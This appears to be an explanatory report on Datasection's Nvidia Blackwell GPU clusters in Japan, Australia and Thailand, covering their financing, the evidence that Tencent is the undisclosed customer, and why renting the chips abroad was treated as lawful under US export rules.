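# Datasection's Nvidia Blackwell clusters and their reported use by Tencent

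## What Datasection is and what it built

Datasection Inc. (データセクション) is a small Tokyo-listed company that moved from data analysis into AI infrastructure in 2024. It then ordered about 15,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell AI chips for data centres in Japan and Australia. In December 2025 Barron's and the Financial Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that the main user was Tencent, a Chinese internet group that cannot buy those chips for use in China. Under the prevailing reading of US export rules, such a rental was lawful. Since 19 November 2026, however, a Commerce Department rule has required licences for chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China.

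The chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of processor that developers use to train and run AI models. A GPU does many simple calculations at once, which suits the arithmetic inside a neural network. Blackwell is the Nvidia generation that includes the B200 and the later, more powerful B300. Each server in Datasection's orders holds eight chips, and operators network hundreds of servers into a cluster so that they can work on one job. Training a large model requires a cluster because the chips have to exchange intermediate results continually. In its *First Quarter Financial Results for the Fiscal Year Ending March 2027* (2026), Datasection calls itself a neocloud, a company whose main business is renting out AI chips.

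### From social media analysis to AI infrastructure

Datasection's older products include tools for analysing social media, mining text and warning clients of trouble online, according to Morningstar's *Datasection Inc*. It also did systems integration and sold FollowUP, an in-store camera tool for retailers, mainly in South America. Datasection's annual securities report, *有価証券報告書* (2025), shows that sales doubled from ¥1.4 billion in the year to March 2021 to ¥2.9 billion (about $20 million) in the year to March 2025, but that the company made a net loss in four of those five years.

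In January 2024, Datasection agreed to sell 2.23 million new shares for ¥682 million to First Plus Financial Holdings, a Singapore investment company (Datasection, 2024). The payment arrived on 29 February, according to Datasection's *Notice on Completion of Payment for New Shares* (2024), and First Plus became the largest shareholder. Shinichi Iwata was then president and chief executive. By June 2025, Norihiko Ishihara held both posts, after a management reorganisation that Datasection linked to its new AI data centre business.

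The first attempt at that business failed. Supermicro, an American server maker, had announced plans for an AI data centre in Japan with Datasection, the telecoms operator KDDI and the electronics company Sharp. In December 2024 Datasection ended talks on the site, in Sakai near Osaka, and turned to other server suppliers (Datasection, 2024). The new business had no sales in the year to March 2025.

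Besides hardware, Datasection offers TAIZA, software that it launched in March 2025 and first described as an algorithm for running large GPU clusters efficiently. w.media's *Japan’s Datasection bets on dominance with GPU supercluster ambitions* describes a fuller cloud system for managing GPUs in several countries together, which Datasection operates with CUDO Ventures of London. Lee and Chen's *Inventec wins Datasection server deal to supply first B300 AI supercluster* repeats the claim that TAIZA raises utilisation and lowers costs, but gives no measurements. Datasection calls the software proprietary, but commissioned its development from NowNaw Japan, a Tokyo cloud company that is also the intermediary in Datasection's largest contracts. NowNaw signs with Datasection and passes the computing power on to the customer.

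### The clusters, site by site

Datasection placed its first order in early July 2025, buying 625 servers with 5,000 B200 chips from Giga Computing, a Taiwanese subsidiary of Gigabyte, for an estimated $272 million, according to its *Notice Regarding the Acquisition of Fixed Assets* (2025). The servers were for a planned data centre in Osaka prefecture. Within a week Datasection had a contract for that site through NowNaw, which it announced in its *Notice Regarding Receipt of Large-Scale Order* (2025). It has described the customer only as one of the world's largest cloud service providers. Part of the shipment arrived in August, according to Datasection's *The First Shipment of GPU Servers Equipped with NVIDIA B200s Has Arrived* (2025). The company put the finished cluster's power at more than 100 exaFLOPS, or 100 quintillion operations per second. That figure counts operations on four-bit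 numbers, so it is not comparable with the usual supercomputer rankings, which count operations on 64-bit numbers.

The Osaka cluster never opened in that form. The customer wanted a shorter delay between sending data and getting a response, so Datasection moved the project to Inzai, a city in Chiba prefecture near Tokyo (Datasection, *固定資産（NVIDIA 製 B300 を搭載した GPU サーバー）の取得に関するお知らせ*, 2026). It also switched to B300 chips, and in May 2026 it ordered 635 servers with 5,080 of them for Inzai from Compal, another Taiwanese manufacturer, for $325 million (Datasection, 2026). Deliveries began in July, when Datasection was still preparing the site for operation (Datasection, 2026).

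It is unclear what happened to the 5,000 B200 chips. The August 2026 results presentation lists only B300 chips at the first Japanese site. It also lists two later Japanese projects in the pipeline, each with 5,000 B200 chips, but doesn't link them to the Giga Computing order. The accounts suggest that Datasection never took the full order onto its own books. Datasection's *Consolidated Financial Results for the First Quarter* (2026) reports property, plant and equipment of ¥5.0 billion at the end of March 2026, well below the order's purchase price of about ¥39 billion. Depreciation in the following three months was ¥134 million, whereas the B200 servers alone would have added nearly ¥2 billion a quarter if depreciated over five years. A lease, a resale or a purchase that was never completed could explain the gap.

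Datasection planned a cluster twice as large in Sydney. The October 2025 contract, again through NowNaw and with the same customer, was for 10,000 B200 chips, according to Datasection's *大口受注に関するお知らせ* (2025). In December, Datasection (2025) instead ordered 10,000 B300 chips in 1,250 servers from the Taiwanese manufacturer Inventec. The parties then signed the customer contract again to reflect the more powerful chip, and the customer agreed to pay extra for setting up a cluster for its exclusive use, according to Datasection's *(Change to Disclosure Items) Notice Regarding Large-Scale Order* (2025). The chips cost $521 million, according to MEXC's *Tencent uses Datasection’s Osaka and Sydney data centers* (2025), a repost of press coverage on a cryptocurrency exchange's website and a weaker source than a filing. In the same article, Ishihara explained the larger scale by saying that 5,000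 B200 chips had been enough for AI models less than half a year earlier, but that 10,000 should now be the minimum.

The Thai project, at a site near Bangkok, is for a different customer, a large US technology company. In June 2026 Datasection ordered 587 servers with 4,696 B200 chips for it from ASRock Rack of Taiwan, through a new London subsidiary (Datasection, 2026). Thailand's Board of Investment approved the project in July.

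| Site | Chips and servers | Supplier | Price | Status in mid-August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Osaka prefecture | 5,000 B200 in 625 servers | Giga Computing | $272m (estimate) | Part delivered August 2025; project moved to Inzai; later use of the chips unclear |
| Inzai, Chiba | 5,080 B300 in 635 servers | Compal | $325m | Deliveries under way since July 2026; full operation delayed |
| Sydney | 10,000 B300 in 1,250 servers | Inventec | $521m (press report) | Ordered December 2025; full operation delayed |
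| Near Bangkok | 4,696 B200 in 587 servers | ASRock Rack | – | Ordered June 2026; full operation delayed |

The 15,000 chips cited in press reports are the combined Osaka and Sydney orders. In May 2026, Datasection had nine projects in its pipeline, totaling 300,000 GPUs, including 70,000 in the United Arab Emirates. Most of these are plans without an announced purchase.

None of the four sites in the table was in full operation in August 2026, yet Datasection had been selling computing power since September 2025. According to Datasection's *Notice Regarding Progress of Previously Disclosed Matter* (2026), the customer had asked for capacity early, and Datasection supplied it from GPUs belonging to an unnamed overseas company. Datasection bought that capacity through Inno Japan, a company that NowNaw had set up, and sold it through NowNaw, so the same group handled both the purchase and the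 sale. The service brought in about $33 million a month in early 2026. In December 2025, the service ran, at least in large part, on another company's hardware, and Datasection has not disclosed where that hardware was. This casts doubt on the claim in the MEXC repost that a site outside Osaka "now runs" thousands of chips for Tencent.

In August 2026 Datasection withdrew from this arrangement, retroactive to 1 April, in return for a $35 million fee from NowNaw. The fee made up ¥5.6 billion of the ¥6.3 billion in sales for April to June. Without it, the quarter's operating profit of ¥4.8 billion would have been a loss of about ¥0.7 billion. The company kept its sales forecast of ¥162 billion for the year to March 2027, although about 98% of that was to come from the service it had just given up and from the three delayed sites in Japan, Australia and Thailand. Datasection expects other large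 orders to make up the shortfall.

### How a small company paid for it

The Osaka order cost about thirteen times Datasection's annual sales. In July 2025, the company planned to cover ¥4.9 billion of the cost with advance payments from customers and to borrow the other ¥34.3 billion based on the contract through NowNaw.

Datasection's *発行登録追補書類* (2025), a securities filing from September 2025, gives the terms of that contract. The customer would pay $135 million a year, or $406 million over three years, and Datasection could extend the contract by two years, for a total of $677 million. Datasection's costs over the first three years would be $414 million, made up of $272 million for the servers, $15 million for related equipment and some $127 million in running costs (about ¥520 million a month). The initial term would therefore have made a slight loss even before interest, and the profit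 would have come in the fourth and fifth years. Ishihara spreads the cost of GPUs over five years in the accounts, so the business depends on chips still earning good money after newer generations have arrived.

Datasection was slow to find lenders. In September 2025 it had paid only $20 million of the $272 million, and its total borrowings at the end of June 2026 were still only about ¥0.5 billion. In May 2026 it gave an unnamed investment firm the exclusive right to arrange between $500 million and $1 billion of financing for GPU servers. Customers were not yet providing much cash either. Datasection (2026) reported an operating cash outflow of ¥4.9 billion for the year to March 2026, despite a net profit of ¥2.8 billion, and customers still owed it ¥11.2 billion at the end of that year. Financing brought in ¥13.1 billion over the same year, most of which must have come from new shares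 because Datasection had so little debt.

### First Plus, the warrants and the votes

First Plus bought those shares. It was established in November 2019 and its chief executive is Li Zhibo, according to First Plus Financial Holdings' large-shareholding report, *大量保有報告書* (2024). Another Singapore company, Livia & Harriet, owns all of First Plus, and the MEXC repost describes the ultimate owner as a Chinese national. First Plus also introduced Datasection to a large Taiwanese server supplier, opened a $35 million credit line and holds the right to nominate two directors, which it had not used as of August 2025.

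In October 2025 Datasection issued warrants to First Plus, giving it the right to buy 44 million new shares at ¥1,250 each. The warrants would raise about ¥55 billion if First Plus used them all within a year. Press reports rounded this to ¥50 billion. Datasection had only 22.1 million shares outstanding at the time, so full exercise would have diluted existing holders by 199%, reducing a 10% stake to about 3.3%. The exercise price was 53% below the market price of ¥2,666. Datasection's audit committee warned that the terms might count as unduly favourable to First Plus, and the board made the issue conditional on a special resolution of the shareholders.

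First Plus did not have ¥55 billion. It expected to raise about ¥11.5 billion by cashing in part of a fund, and Datasection's filing allows for First Plus to repeatedly exercise some warrants, sell the shares on the market and use the proceeds to exercise more. Much of the money would then come from ordinary buyers of Datasection shares, and only while the share price stayed above ¥1,250. By 14 August 2026, First Plus had exercised 31% of the warrants and paid in ¥17.2 billion. Datasection would receive the other ¥37.8 billion only if First Plus exercised the rest before they expired on 19 October.

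If First Plus had exercised all the warrants and sold no shares, it would have held 70% of the votes. Datasection presented the deal as fundraising, not a change of control, and planned a clause that would bar First Plus from holding more than 33% of the shares without the company's consent. Japan's Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act also requires foreign investors to notify the government and wait for a review before they buy into companies in certain sectors. In 2025, First Plus paid in advance for 1,488,000 shares under an older set of warrants, and Datasection could not issue the shares until this review was over.

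In November 2025 First Plus transferred the votes on its 1,488,000 new shares, and on another 3,080,000 from new warrants, to Earth Elements Capital, a Tokyo advisory firm with capital of ¥10 million. This made Earth Elements Capital the largest holder of votes, with 17.2%. According to Datasection's *Notice Regarding Changes in Major Shareholders and the Largest Major Shareholder* (2025), First Plus said that it did not want the votes, that it wished to provide funds promptly and that Earth Elements Capital does not take instructions from it. Ishihara said, in an account reposted by MEXC, that First Plus had given up the votes to avoid scrutiny under Japan's foreign exchange controls. The two explanations are compatible, since a review takes time and Datasection had servers to pay for. First Plus kept the new shares and the right to sell them. It also kept the votes on the 2.23 million shares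 it had bought in 2024, which the disclosed transfers did not cover.

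## The evidence that Tencent is the customer

Datasection has never named the customer for its Osaka and Sydney clusters. Press reports use "customer" loosely, and it can mean the company that signs the contract, the company that uses the chips or the group that controls the user. NowNaw signs with Datasection, and Tencent is reportedly the user. But Tencent has many subsidiaries, and none of the published accounts discussed here identifies which one deals with NowNaw. Tencent Holdings in China would be the ultimate parent in any case.

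### The contract chain

On 4 July 2025, Datasection's *アジア最大級の日本初となる NVIDIA B200 搭載 AIスーパークラスターの構築を発表* (2025) announced the Osaka cluster as a response to a request from a potential customer, one of the world's largest cloud service providers. Six days later, Datasection announced the contract, made through an intermediary, NowNaw. According to MEXC, Ishihara said that contracts run through a partner to protect client data.

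NowNaw is a private company, founded in October 2022 with capital of ¥10 million (about $70,000). In December 2025 Reika Omi headed the company and owned 90% of it. By August 2026 Yuki Azuma was its head and held the 90% stake. Datasection reported the change without explaining it. Datasection withholds NowNaw's accounts, citing confidentiality. It reports no shareholding or personnel ties between the two companies, but it pays NowNaw to help operate and maintain its data centres.

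It is unclear how much of the risk NowNaw carries. Datasection calls it an agent, which would normally mean that it acts on someone else's behalf. But in the same notice Datasection mentions contractual risks that NowNaw bears in relation to the customer, so NowNaw seems to have obligations of its own. If the customer stopped paying and had given no guarantee, Datasection might have a claim only against NowNaw, which has very little capital.

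Datasection has disclosed three contracts with this customer and revisions to two of them. The Sydney contract changed along with the chips, and the interim service contract got a higher fee and a longer term.

| Contract | Date | Term | Value | Position in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Osaka, 5,000 B200 | Announced 10 July 2025 | 3 years, plus 2 at Datasection's option | $135m a year; $406m over three years, $677m over five | In force; project moved to Inzai |
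| Sydney, 10,000 B200 | 3 October 2025 | 3 years, plus 2 at Datasection's option | $266m a year; $800m over three years, $1,334m over five | Replaced in December 2025 |
| Sydney, revised for 10,000 B300 | 19 December 2025 | 3 years, plus 2 at Datasection's option | $297m a year; $891m over three years, $1,485m over five; plus a $74m setup fee | In force; opening delayed |
| Interim service on another company's GPUs | September 2025; revision announced January 2026 | To 14 September 2027, renewing automatically | About $33m a month in early 2026 | Ended, with effect from 1 April 2026 |

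If the customer pays for every hour of the year, the Osaka price is about $3.09 per chip per hour, and the revised Sydney price is $3.39 before the setup fee. The option to extend belongs to Datasection, not the customer, and the five-year totals assume the same annual price throughout. Datasection can therefore hold the customer to 2025 prices in the fourth and fifth years, when newer chips will probably have made Blackwell cheaper to rent. That is a generous term for a very large customer to grant a very small supplier, and its value depends on whether NowNaw can enforce it further down the chain.

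Datasection's notices of these contracts contain no cancellation terms. According to MEXC's account of the Financial Times report, Datasection can cancel if US–China rules tighten again, but MEXC doesn't mention whether the customer can also leave. Ishihara said that demand made customers easy to replace and that in the worst case "we may have to stop the operation for, let's say, one week". This looks optimistic for Sydney. When Datasection revised the contract there, it explained that the setup fee also covers network and security design for this one customer, and another tenant might need a different design.

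Datasection and NowNaw agreed to end the interim contract early. Datasection based its $35 million exit fee on the gross profit it had expected over the remaining 18 months, roughly. At $33 million a month, that implies a margin of about 6%, with nearly all the customer's money going to the hardware's owner and other costs. The agreement describes the payment as a "project structuring and referral fee", which NowNaw would have little reason to pay for a project that was closing. The customer has therefore probably kept the service without Datasection as an intermediary.

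The filings contain little else about the customer. Datasection withholds the customer's name at the customer's request and reports no shareholding, personnel or related-party ties with it. Datasection confirms that the same customer is behind all three contracts, so identifying the user for one contract identifies it for all three. The description "one of the world's largest cloud service providers" fits Tencent, but also Alibaba, Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

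### What each report rests on

The American short seller Wolfpack Research was the first to name Tencent publicly, two months before the newspapers did. In a report published on 8 October 2025, it alleged that Tencent "is the company's sole major customer" and was behind the planned B200 cluster in Japan, likely in violation of US export controls. The Bear Cave (2025), a newsletter that follows such reports, quoted these passages. Wolfpack also pointed out that Datasection had appointed John Ellis Bush Jr., a son of the former Florida governor Jeb Bush, as a director.

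Wolfpack presumably had a short position in Datasection, which means it had borrowed shares and sold them, and would profit if it could buy them back at a lower price. Later that month it announced a short position in another company, Datavault AI, and that company's shares dropped 9.5%, as Investing.com reported in *Datavault AI stock tumbles after Wolfpack Research reveals short position* (2025). MEXC lists Wolfpack's attack among the reasons Datasection's shares had fallen from their summer high of more than ¥4,000.

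Wolfpack's financial interest is a reason to check its claims, some of which fit the filings. Datasection had revenue of ¥33.6 billion in the year to March 2026, almost entirely from AI infrastructure, according to w.media. None of its own clusters was yet in full operation, so most of that money probably came from the unnamed customer through the interim service. Datasection had also expected the interim service to bring in ¥79.9 billion the following year, about half its sales forecast. "Sole major customer" was therefore a fair description, though these figures don't show who the customer was.

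Other allegations are harder to assess. Buyside Digest's *Datasection Inc (3905 JP)* summarises Wolfpack's allegation that talks with Japanese banks collapsed once the supposed illegality became evident. Datasection did fail to raise the loan it had planned for Osaka, but a company of its size would have struggled to borrow that much anyway, so this does little to support Wolfpack's explanation. The same summary calls Tencent "U.S.-blacklisted", which probably refers to the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, known as the 1260H list. In December 2025 the House Select Committee on China (2025) praised the Pentagon for adding Tencent to the list in January of that year. The list is separate from the export controls that Wolfpack accused Datasection of breaking.

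Barron's named Tencent in December, relying on one person familiar with the matter. *Nvidia Blackwell Chips Reach China's Tencent Via Japanese Cloud Service* (Suresh, 2025), which Asianet Newsable carried on 19 December, reports that this person learned of the connection through business dealings in Japan. The person could have been close to the project or could have heard about it from a supplier. The other details in Suresh's summary, such as the 15,000 chips, the two cities and the phrase about one of the world's largest cloud providers, were already in Datasection's announcements.

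By 22 December the Financial Times had published its own report, citing several people familiar with the matter. Zuhair's *China's Tencent Gains Access to the "Banned" NVIDIA's Blackwell B200 AI Chips* quotes the report as saying that Datasection had won more than $1.2 billion in contracts with one large customer for "a significant portion" of its 15,000 Blackwell chips. The newspaper's sources identified the customer, which dealt with Datasection through a third party, as Tencent. MEXC adds that people with knowledge of the Sydney project expected Tencent to be the main user there.

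The $1.2 billion matches the sum of two published figures, $406 million for Osaka and $800 million for Sydney, so it is not independent evidence of the link to Tencent. It was also slightly out of date, since Datasection had raised the Sydney price on 19 December, bringing the three-year total to about $1.37 billion including the setup fee. The Financial Times did add a second set of sources naming Tencent.

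Those sources may have been less exact about the hardware. According to Benzinga's account of the report, *Tencent Taps Nvidia Blackwell AI Chips Through Japan Cloud Deal* (2025), the chips Tencent used were in an Osaka-area data centre and belonged to Datasection. That is hard to reconcile with Datasection's disclosure that the interim service used another company's GPUs. If this was a mistake, it affects where the chips were and who owned them more than who was using them.

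Benzinga, Zuhair, MEXC and many other web pages all rely on the Financial Times, so their agreement adds no evidence. The remaining sources are Wolfpack, Barron's and the Financial Times, which may not be fully independent of one another. Wolfpack's report had been public for two months, and a newspaper's source could have read it or spoken to the same people.

### How the companies replied

None of the companies has denied that Tencent is the customer, though each had a chance to. Ishihara told Barron's, "I don't say yes; I don't say no." He mentioned only a "major customer" to the Financial Times, citing confidentiality. Tencent neither confirmed nor denied the arrangement, saying that it follows all laws and that its use of cloud services is "both transparent and legal". None of these accounts includes a comment from NowNaw.

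Suresh reports that an Nvidia spokesperson defended the practice in general, saying that the export rules were designed to let "approved firms" build and run clouds outside controlled countries, and that winning their business served American interests. Earlier that month, Nvidia had denied a report that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, was using Blackwell chips. Nvidia did not deny the Tencent report, but this is only weak evidence that the report was true, since Nvidia may not have wanted to discuss a buyer's clients.

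Datasection responded on the day Wolfpack's report came out. Its *Notice Concerning the Report Released Today by Wolfpack Research* (2025) "categorically denies" that the company broke export controls, citing confirmation from lawyers in the United States and Japan. On 31 July 2026, Datasection sued Wolfpack in the federal court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania. It wants the report withdrawn and unspecified damages for harm to its reputation, according to its *Notice Concerning the Filing of a Lawsuit* (2026). Both notices dispute the claim of illegality without mentioning Tencent. If Wolfpack defends its report in court, it could seek documents that identify the customer.

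Tencent is probably the customer. Two newspapers identified it, the description in the filings fits, and Datasection has contested the legal accusation but not the identification. But nobody has published a contract, an invoice or an on-the-record statement confirming this.

### The approval that Ishihara described

According to MEXC, Ishihara also said that the US Commerce Department and Nvidia had approved the use of the GPUs. He did not explain what kind of approval they gave, and the possible kinds differ greatly.

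The strongest evidence would be a licence from BIS, the Commerce Department's export control bureau, granted with the knowledge that Tencent would use the chips. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that BIS requires a licence to send advanced chips to any company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China. But the requirement applies to the company receiving the chips, here Datasection. BIS might instead have cleared the delivery because Datasection is Japanese, without considering who would rent the chips afterwards, or officials might have told Datasection informally that it needed no licence.

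Nvidia's approval would be a commercial decision. Nvidia can refuse to supply a buyer and may check the buyer's plans, but it has no power to license exports. Its approval would show that it was comfortable with Datasection, and perhaps that it knew who the customer was.

Datasection's notices are some evidence that it had no formal licence for Tencent's use. When the company was accused of breaking export controls, it cited its lawyers in October 2025 and August 2026, although a licence would have been a much more direct answer. It may have had reasons to keep a licence confidential, but Ishihara's remark is not enough to show that Washington knowingly approved the rental to Tencent.

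The main claims stand on very different footings:

| Claim | Grade | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| One large cloud provider is behind all three contracts, through NowNaw | Disclosed | Datasection |
| The Osaka and Sydney contracts were worth $1.2bn over three years before the December revision | Disclosed | Datasection |
| That cloud provider is Tencent | Reported by several outlets | Barron's, one source; Financial Times, several; also alleged by Wolfpack |
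| Datasection can cancel if US–China rules tighten | Reported by one outlet | Financial Times, via MEXC |
| The Commerce Department and Nvidia approved the use of the chips | Reported by one outlet | Ishihara, via MEXC |
| Banks ended talks because the project looked illegal | Alleged by one short seller | Wolfpack, via Buyside Digest |
| NowNaw kept the interim service going without Datasection | Inferred | The terms of the exit fee |

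### What Tencent does with the chips

The largest gap in the evidence is that none of the accounts links a particular Tencent model to Datasection's chips. According to MEXC, the Financial Times reported that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance all train models outside China, citing people familiar with their operations, but that claim is about the companies' overseas computing in general.

The contracts describe a cluster of 10,000 networked chips reserved for one customer, which is well suited to training a large model. But they also show that the customer had the first Japanese project moved from Osaka to Inzai to shorten response times. Distance from users matters little in training, where most of the traffic stays inside the cluster, but it matters when people are waiting for a model's answers. The customer may therefore have wanted the Japanese site at least partly for running finished models.

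Tencent might not be the final user. It sells cloud services, so it could rent the capacity to its own clients. The location of the GPUs behind the interim service is also undisclosed, so it is not known which country the customer's work was running in when the newspapers published their reports.

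## Why renting the chips abroad was treated as lawful

Blackwell chips in Osaka or Sydney are subject to the US Export Administration Regulations (EAR), even though Datasection's suppliers are Taiwanese. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* covers American items anywhere in the world, as well as foreign-made items that are the "direct product" of certain US technology. Whether someone needs a licence depends on who gets the chip, where it goes and what they do with it.

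The EAR mainly control exports, reexports and in-country transfers. An export is a shipment or transmission out of the United States. A reexport is a shipment from one foreign country to another, such as sending a server from Taiwan to Japan. An in-country transfer is "a change in end use or end user" within one foreign country, such as a resale between two Japanese companies. Showing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner can also count as an export or reexport, but renting a chip doesn't normally involve that.

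In the usual cases, a chip moves to another place or changes hands. Remote access involves neither, because the customer sends data and programs to the data centre and gets results back. But the definition of in-country transfer is broader and can cover a chip that gets a new end user without leaving its rack. The case for renting therefore depended on treating the data centre's operator as the end user and the customer as the buyer of a service.

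### The BIS position on cloud computing

In January 2009, BIS issued an advisory opinion in reply to a company's questions about cloud computing. BIS (2009) wrote that providing computing capacity "would not be subject to the EAR" because the provider does not ship or transmit anything to the user. The provider therefore did not have to ask about a customer's nationality. The provider was also not the exporter of any results the customer downloaded.

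BIS extended this in later opinions. In 2014, its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* found that software is not exported when foreign customers use it in the cloud without downloading it. Cloud companies have based their compliance on this understanding for nearly twenty years, according to Wise, a partner at the law firm Crowell & Moring. BIS began restricting AI chip exports to China in 2022, but Chinese companies could generally still use the chips remotely in countries where they needed no licence, as Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) explains.

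The BIS opinions were a thin legal basis for a billion-dollar contract. Latham & Watkins point out that they are specific to their facts and that BIS never meant them as a complete set of rules. The 2009 letter concerned a shared pool of machines, where nobody could tell which machine a customer was using. Datasection's Sydney contract reserves 10,000 specific chips for one customer. The main reasoning still applies because Datasection doesn't ship the customer anything, but a customer with exclusive use of a cluster looks more like an end user than one who rents a few hours on a shared machine.

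BIS may no longer fully accept the older reading. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says that BIS used the November 2026 rule to make "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centres that Chinese companies used remotely.

### How the position applied to Datasection

Datasection could buy the servers without a licence because it is a Japanese company, whereas a Tencent subsidiary in Tokyo would have needed one. Since November 2023, the licence requirement for buyers with a Chinese parent has covered subsidiaries outside China, as BIS confirmed in guidance that Quartz (2026) reported in May 2026. A Chinese national is reportedly behind First Plus, Datasection's main backer, but this probably doesn't make Datasection subject to the requirement, because First Plus and its parent are both based in Singapore.

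BIS did not require a licence for chips sent to Japan or Australia. Once the chips were there, Datasection could keep them in its own data centres and sell computing time. Under this reading, NowNaw's role as intermediary made little difference because it passed on a service, not the chips.

This analysis fits the clusters that Datasection ordered, but not necessarily the interim service, which ran at least largely on another company's GPUs. If that company had a Chinese parent, or the data centre was in a restricted country, delivering the chips would have required a licence. Datasection's disclosures do not rule this out.

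### The limits that still applied

The 2009 opinion left cloud services subject to weapons controls. Americans needed a licence for any service they knew would directly assist work on chemical or biological weapons, or on missiles in certain countries. Under the EAR, "knowledge" includes being aware of a high probability, so the rule could apply even if nobody had told the provider outright.

In guidance issued on 13 May 2025, BIS (2025) warned that a licence might be necessary to supply chips to a data centre company that would use them to train AI models for companies headquartered in China. The same applied to chips that a data centre company already had, if their end use or end user changed so that they would train such models. Americans might also need a licence to support the training.

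The guidance applied only if the supplier, data centre company or American involved knew that the model would be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on "AI Diffusion" Officially Paused* (2025) describes it in the same way. The guidance did not cover renting chips to Tencent to train an ordinary commercial model, or running a finished model. But BIS had accepted that chips could be "transferred" while staying with the same data centre company, which made it harder to argue that remote use could never count as a transfer.

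BIS also warned companies not to "self-blind", or deliberately avoid learning what a customer was doing. Datasection could not safely ignore signs of military use just because it dealt with NowNaw. BIS could also add a foreign company to the Entity List, its main list of restricted foreign companies, for training models that could support such uses, even if the company had broken no rule. Being listed could have cut off Datasection's supply of servers.

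Tencent's own position on the restricted-party lists is mixed:

| List | Main effect | Tencent's status |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon's 1260H list of Chinese military companies | Restricts business with the Pentagon; does not itself require export licences | Added January 2025 |
| BIS Entity List | Suppliers need a licence to send the company controlled items | Apparently not listed in August 2026 |
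| BIS Military End-User List | Suppliers need a licence to send the company certain items | Apparently not listed in August 2026 |

The two "apparently not listed" entries are inferred from Tencent's receipt of chips in August 2026 under the BIS policy for licensing chip sales to China. According to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026), that policy requires exporters seeking a licence to ensure that no party to the deal is on either BIS list. Even if Tencent had been on the Entity List, one could have argued from the reasoning of the 2009 opinion that renting was lawful, because the licence requirement covers items, not services.

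### The AI Diffusion Rule

Much broader export controls almost took effect before Datasection bought any chips. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration's BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with terms that varied by country group. Companies had until 15 May to comply, according to Sidley's *New U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items* (2025). After protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule.

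The rule might not have stopped the purchase, because it had exceptions for companies from close allies, including Japan. Its controls on model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, could have mattered more, because they covered weights produced with controlled chips in foreign data centres. If Tencent had trained a sufficiently powerful unpublished model in Sydney, it might have needed a licence to send the weights to China. Without these controls, Tencent could rent the chips abroad and keep the models it trained on them.

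### Renting in Norway, a smuggling case in Shanghai

ByteDance, the Chinese parent of TikTok, had a similar arrangement in Europe. Morales (2026) reported in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* that the company had gained access to more than 2,000 B200 chips at a Norwegian data centre operated by Nscale, a British neocloud. The contract was with Spring, ByteDance's Singapore subsidiary, which provided 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025. Nscale did not mention ByteDance directly when it filed to list its shares in the United States, and a supporting document described Spring only as a significant customer.

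Spring would have needed a licence to buy the chips, since its parent is in China, but under the prevailing reading it did not need one to rent them. The legal position was much like Datasection's, but the evidence is better because a company document names the tenant, and the tenant's owner is known. The case also shows that Datasection was not unusual in depending on one Chinese customer that its investors could not easily identify.

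Renting chips abroad is different from installing them in China. In November 2026 Bloomberg reported that two Chinese companies had installed Blackwell hardware at a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang, the founder of Megaspeed. Megaspeed, a Singapore neocloud under US investigation, became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026).

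The evidence came from loan documents. One of the companies, Shanghai Shuoyao, had pledged a GB300 NVL72 rack as security for a loan of 96 million yuan ($14 million). According to *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* (Stan, 2026), reporters looked up the rack's serial number in a public warranty database and found that Gigabyte had built it. The other company, Shanghai Kezhan, described a server with Blackwell chips at the same site when it borrowed 90 million yuan in late 2025. Gigabyte would not identify the rack's first buyer, and how the rack reached China is unclear. Shuoyao described its ties to Megaspeed as ordinary commercial cooperation. A Gigabyte subsidiary also took Datasection's first order, but for a different product.

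Sending Blackwell chips to China has always required a US licence, as The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) notes. If nobody had a licence for the rack, someone broke the law, regardless of who owned it or how it was used. The legal difference between the Norwegian and Shanghai cases is therefore clear, but it has little to do with how much computing power a Chinese company gets. The rack holds 72 chips, less than 0.5% of the number Datasection ordered for Japan and Australia.

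### What Tencent could get inside China

By 2026 Tencent could also legally buy some Nvidia chips for use in China. In August, ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s, from the generation before Blackwell, according to TechRepublic's *ByteDance, Tencent Receive 20,000 Nvidia H200 Shipments Under Relaxed Beijing Rules* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. The US government had cleared some Chinese companies to buy up to 100,000 each.

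By then the tighter limit came from Beijing. China's National Development and Reform Commission approves server orders case by case, and the government has told companies to put most of the chips in Hong Kong, partly to protect Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei. Hong Kong is part of China under US export rules but outside the mainland's customs border, so engineers on the mainland use these chips remotely too. Hong Kong is short of space and power. At 700 watts each, 100,000 H200s would draw 70 megawatts before cooling, about 12% of the city's installed data centre capacity of 581 megawatts.

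By Nvidia's specifications, a B200 does roughly 2.3 times as many 16-bit operations per second as an H200. On that measure, the 15,000 Blackwell chips Datasection ordered equal about 34,000 H200s, more than three times Tencent's August delivery. But Datasection's clusters were not yet in full operation that month, so the H200s may have been available to Tencent first.

BIS could limit remote access when a sale needed a licence, as it did with the H200. Morgan Lewis reports that exporters had to confirm that no banned user would get access to the chips, "even remotely or after the sale". Chinese buyers had to screen their own customers for the same reason. Datasection probably needed no licence for its purchases, and if so, BIS had no opportunity to set such conditions.

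### Whether renting defeats the controls

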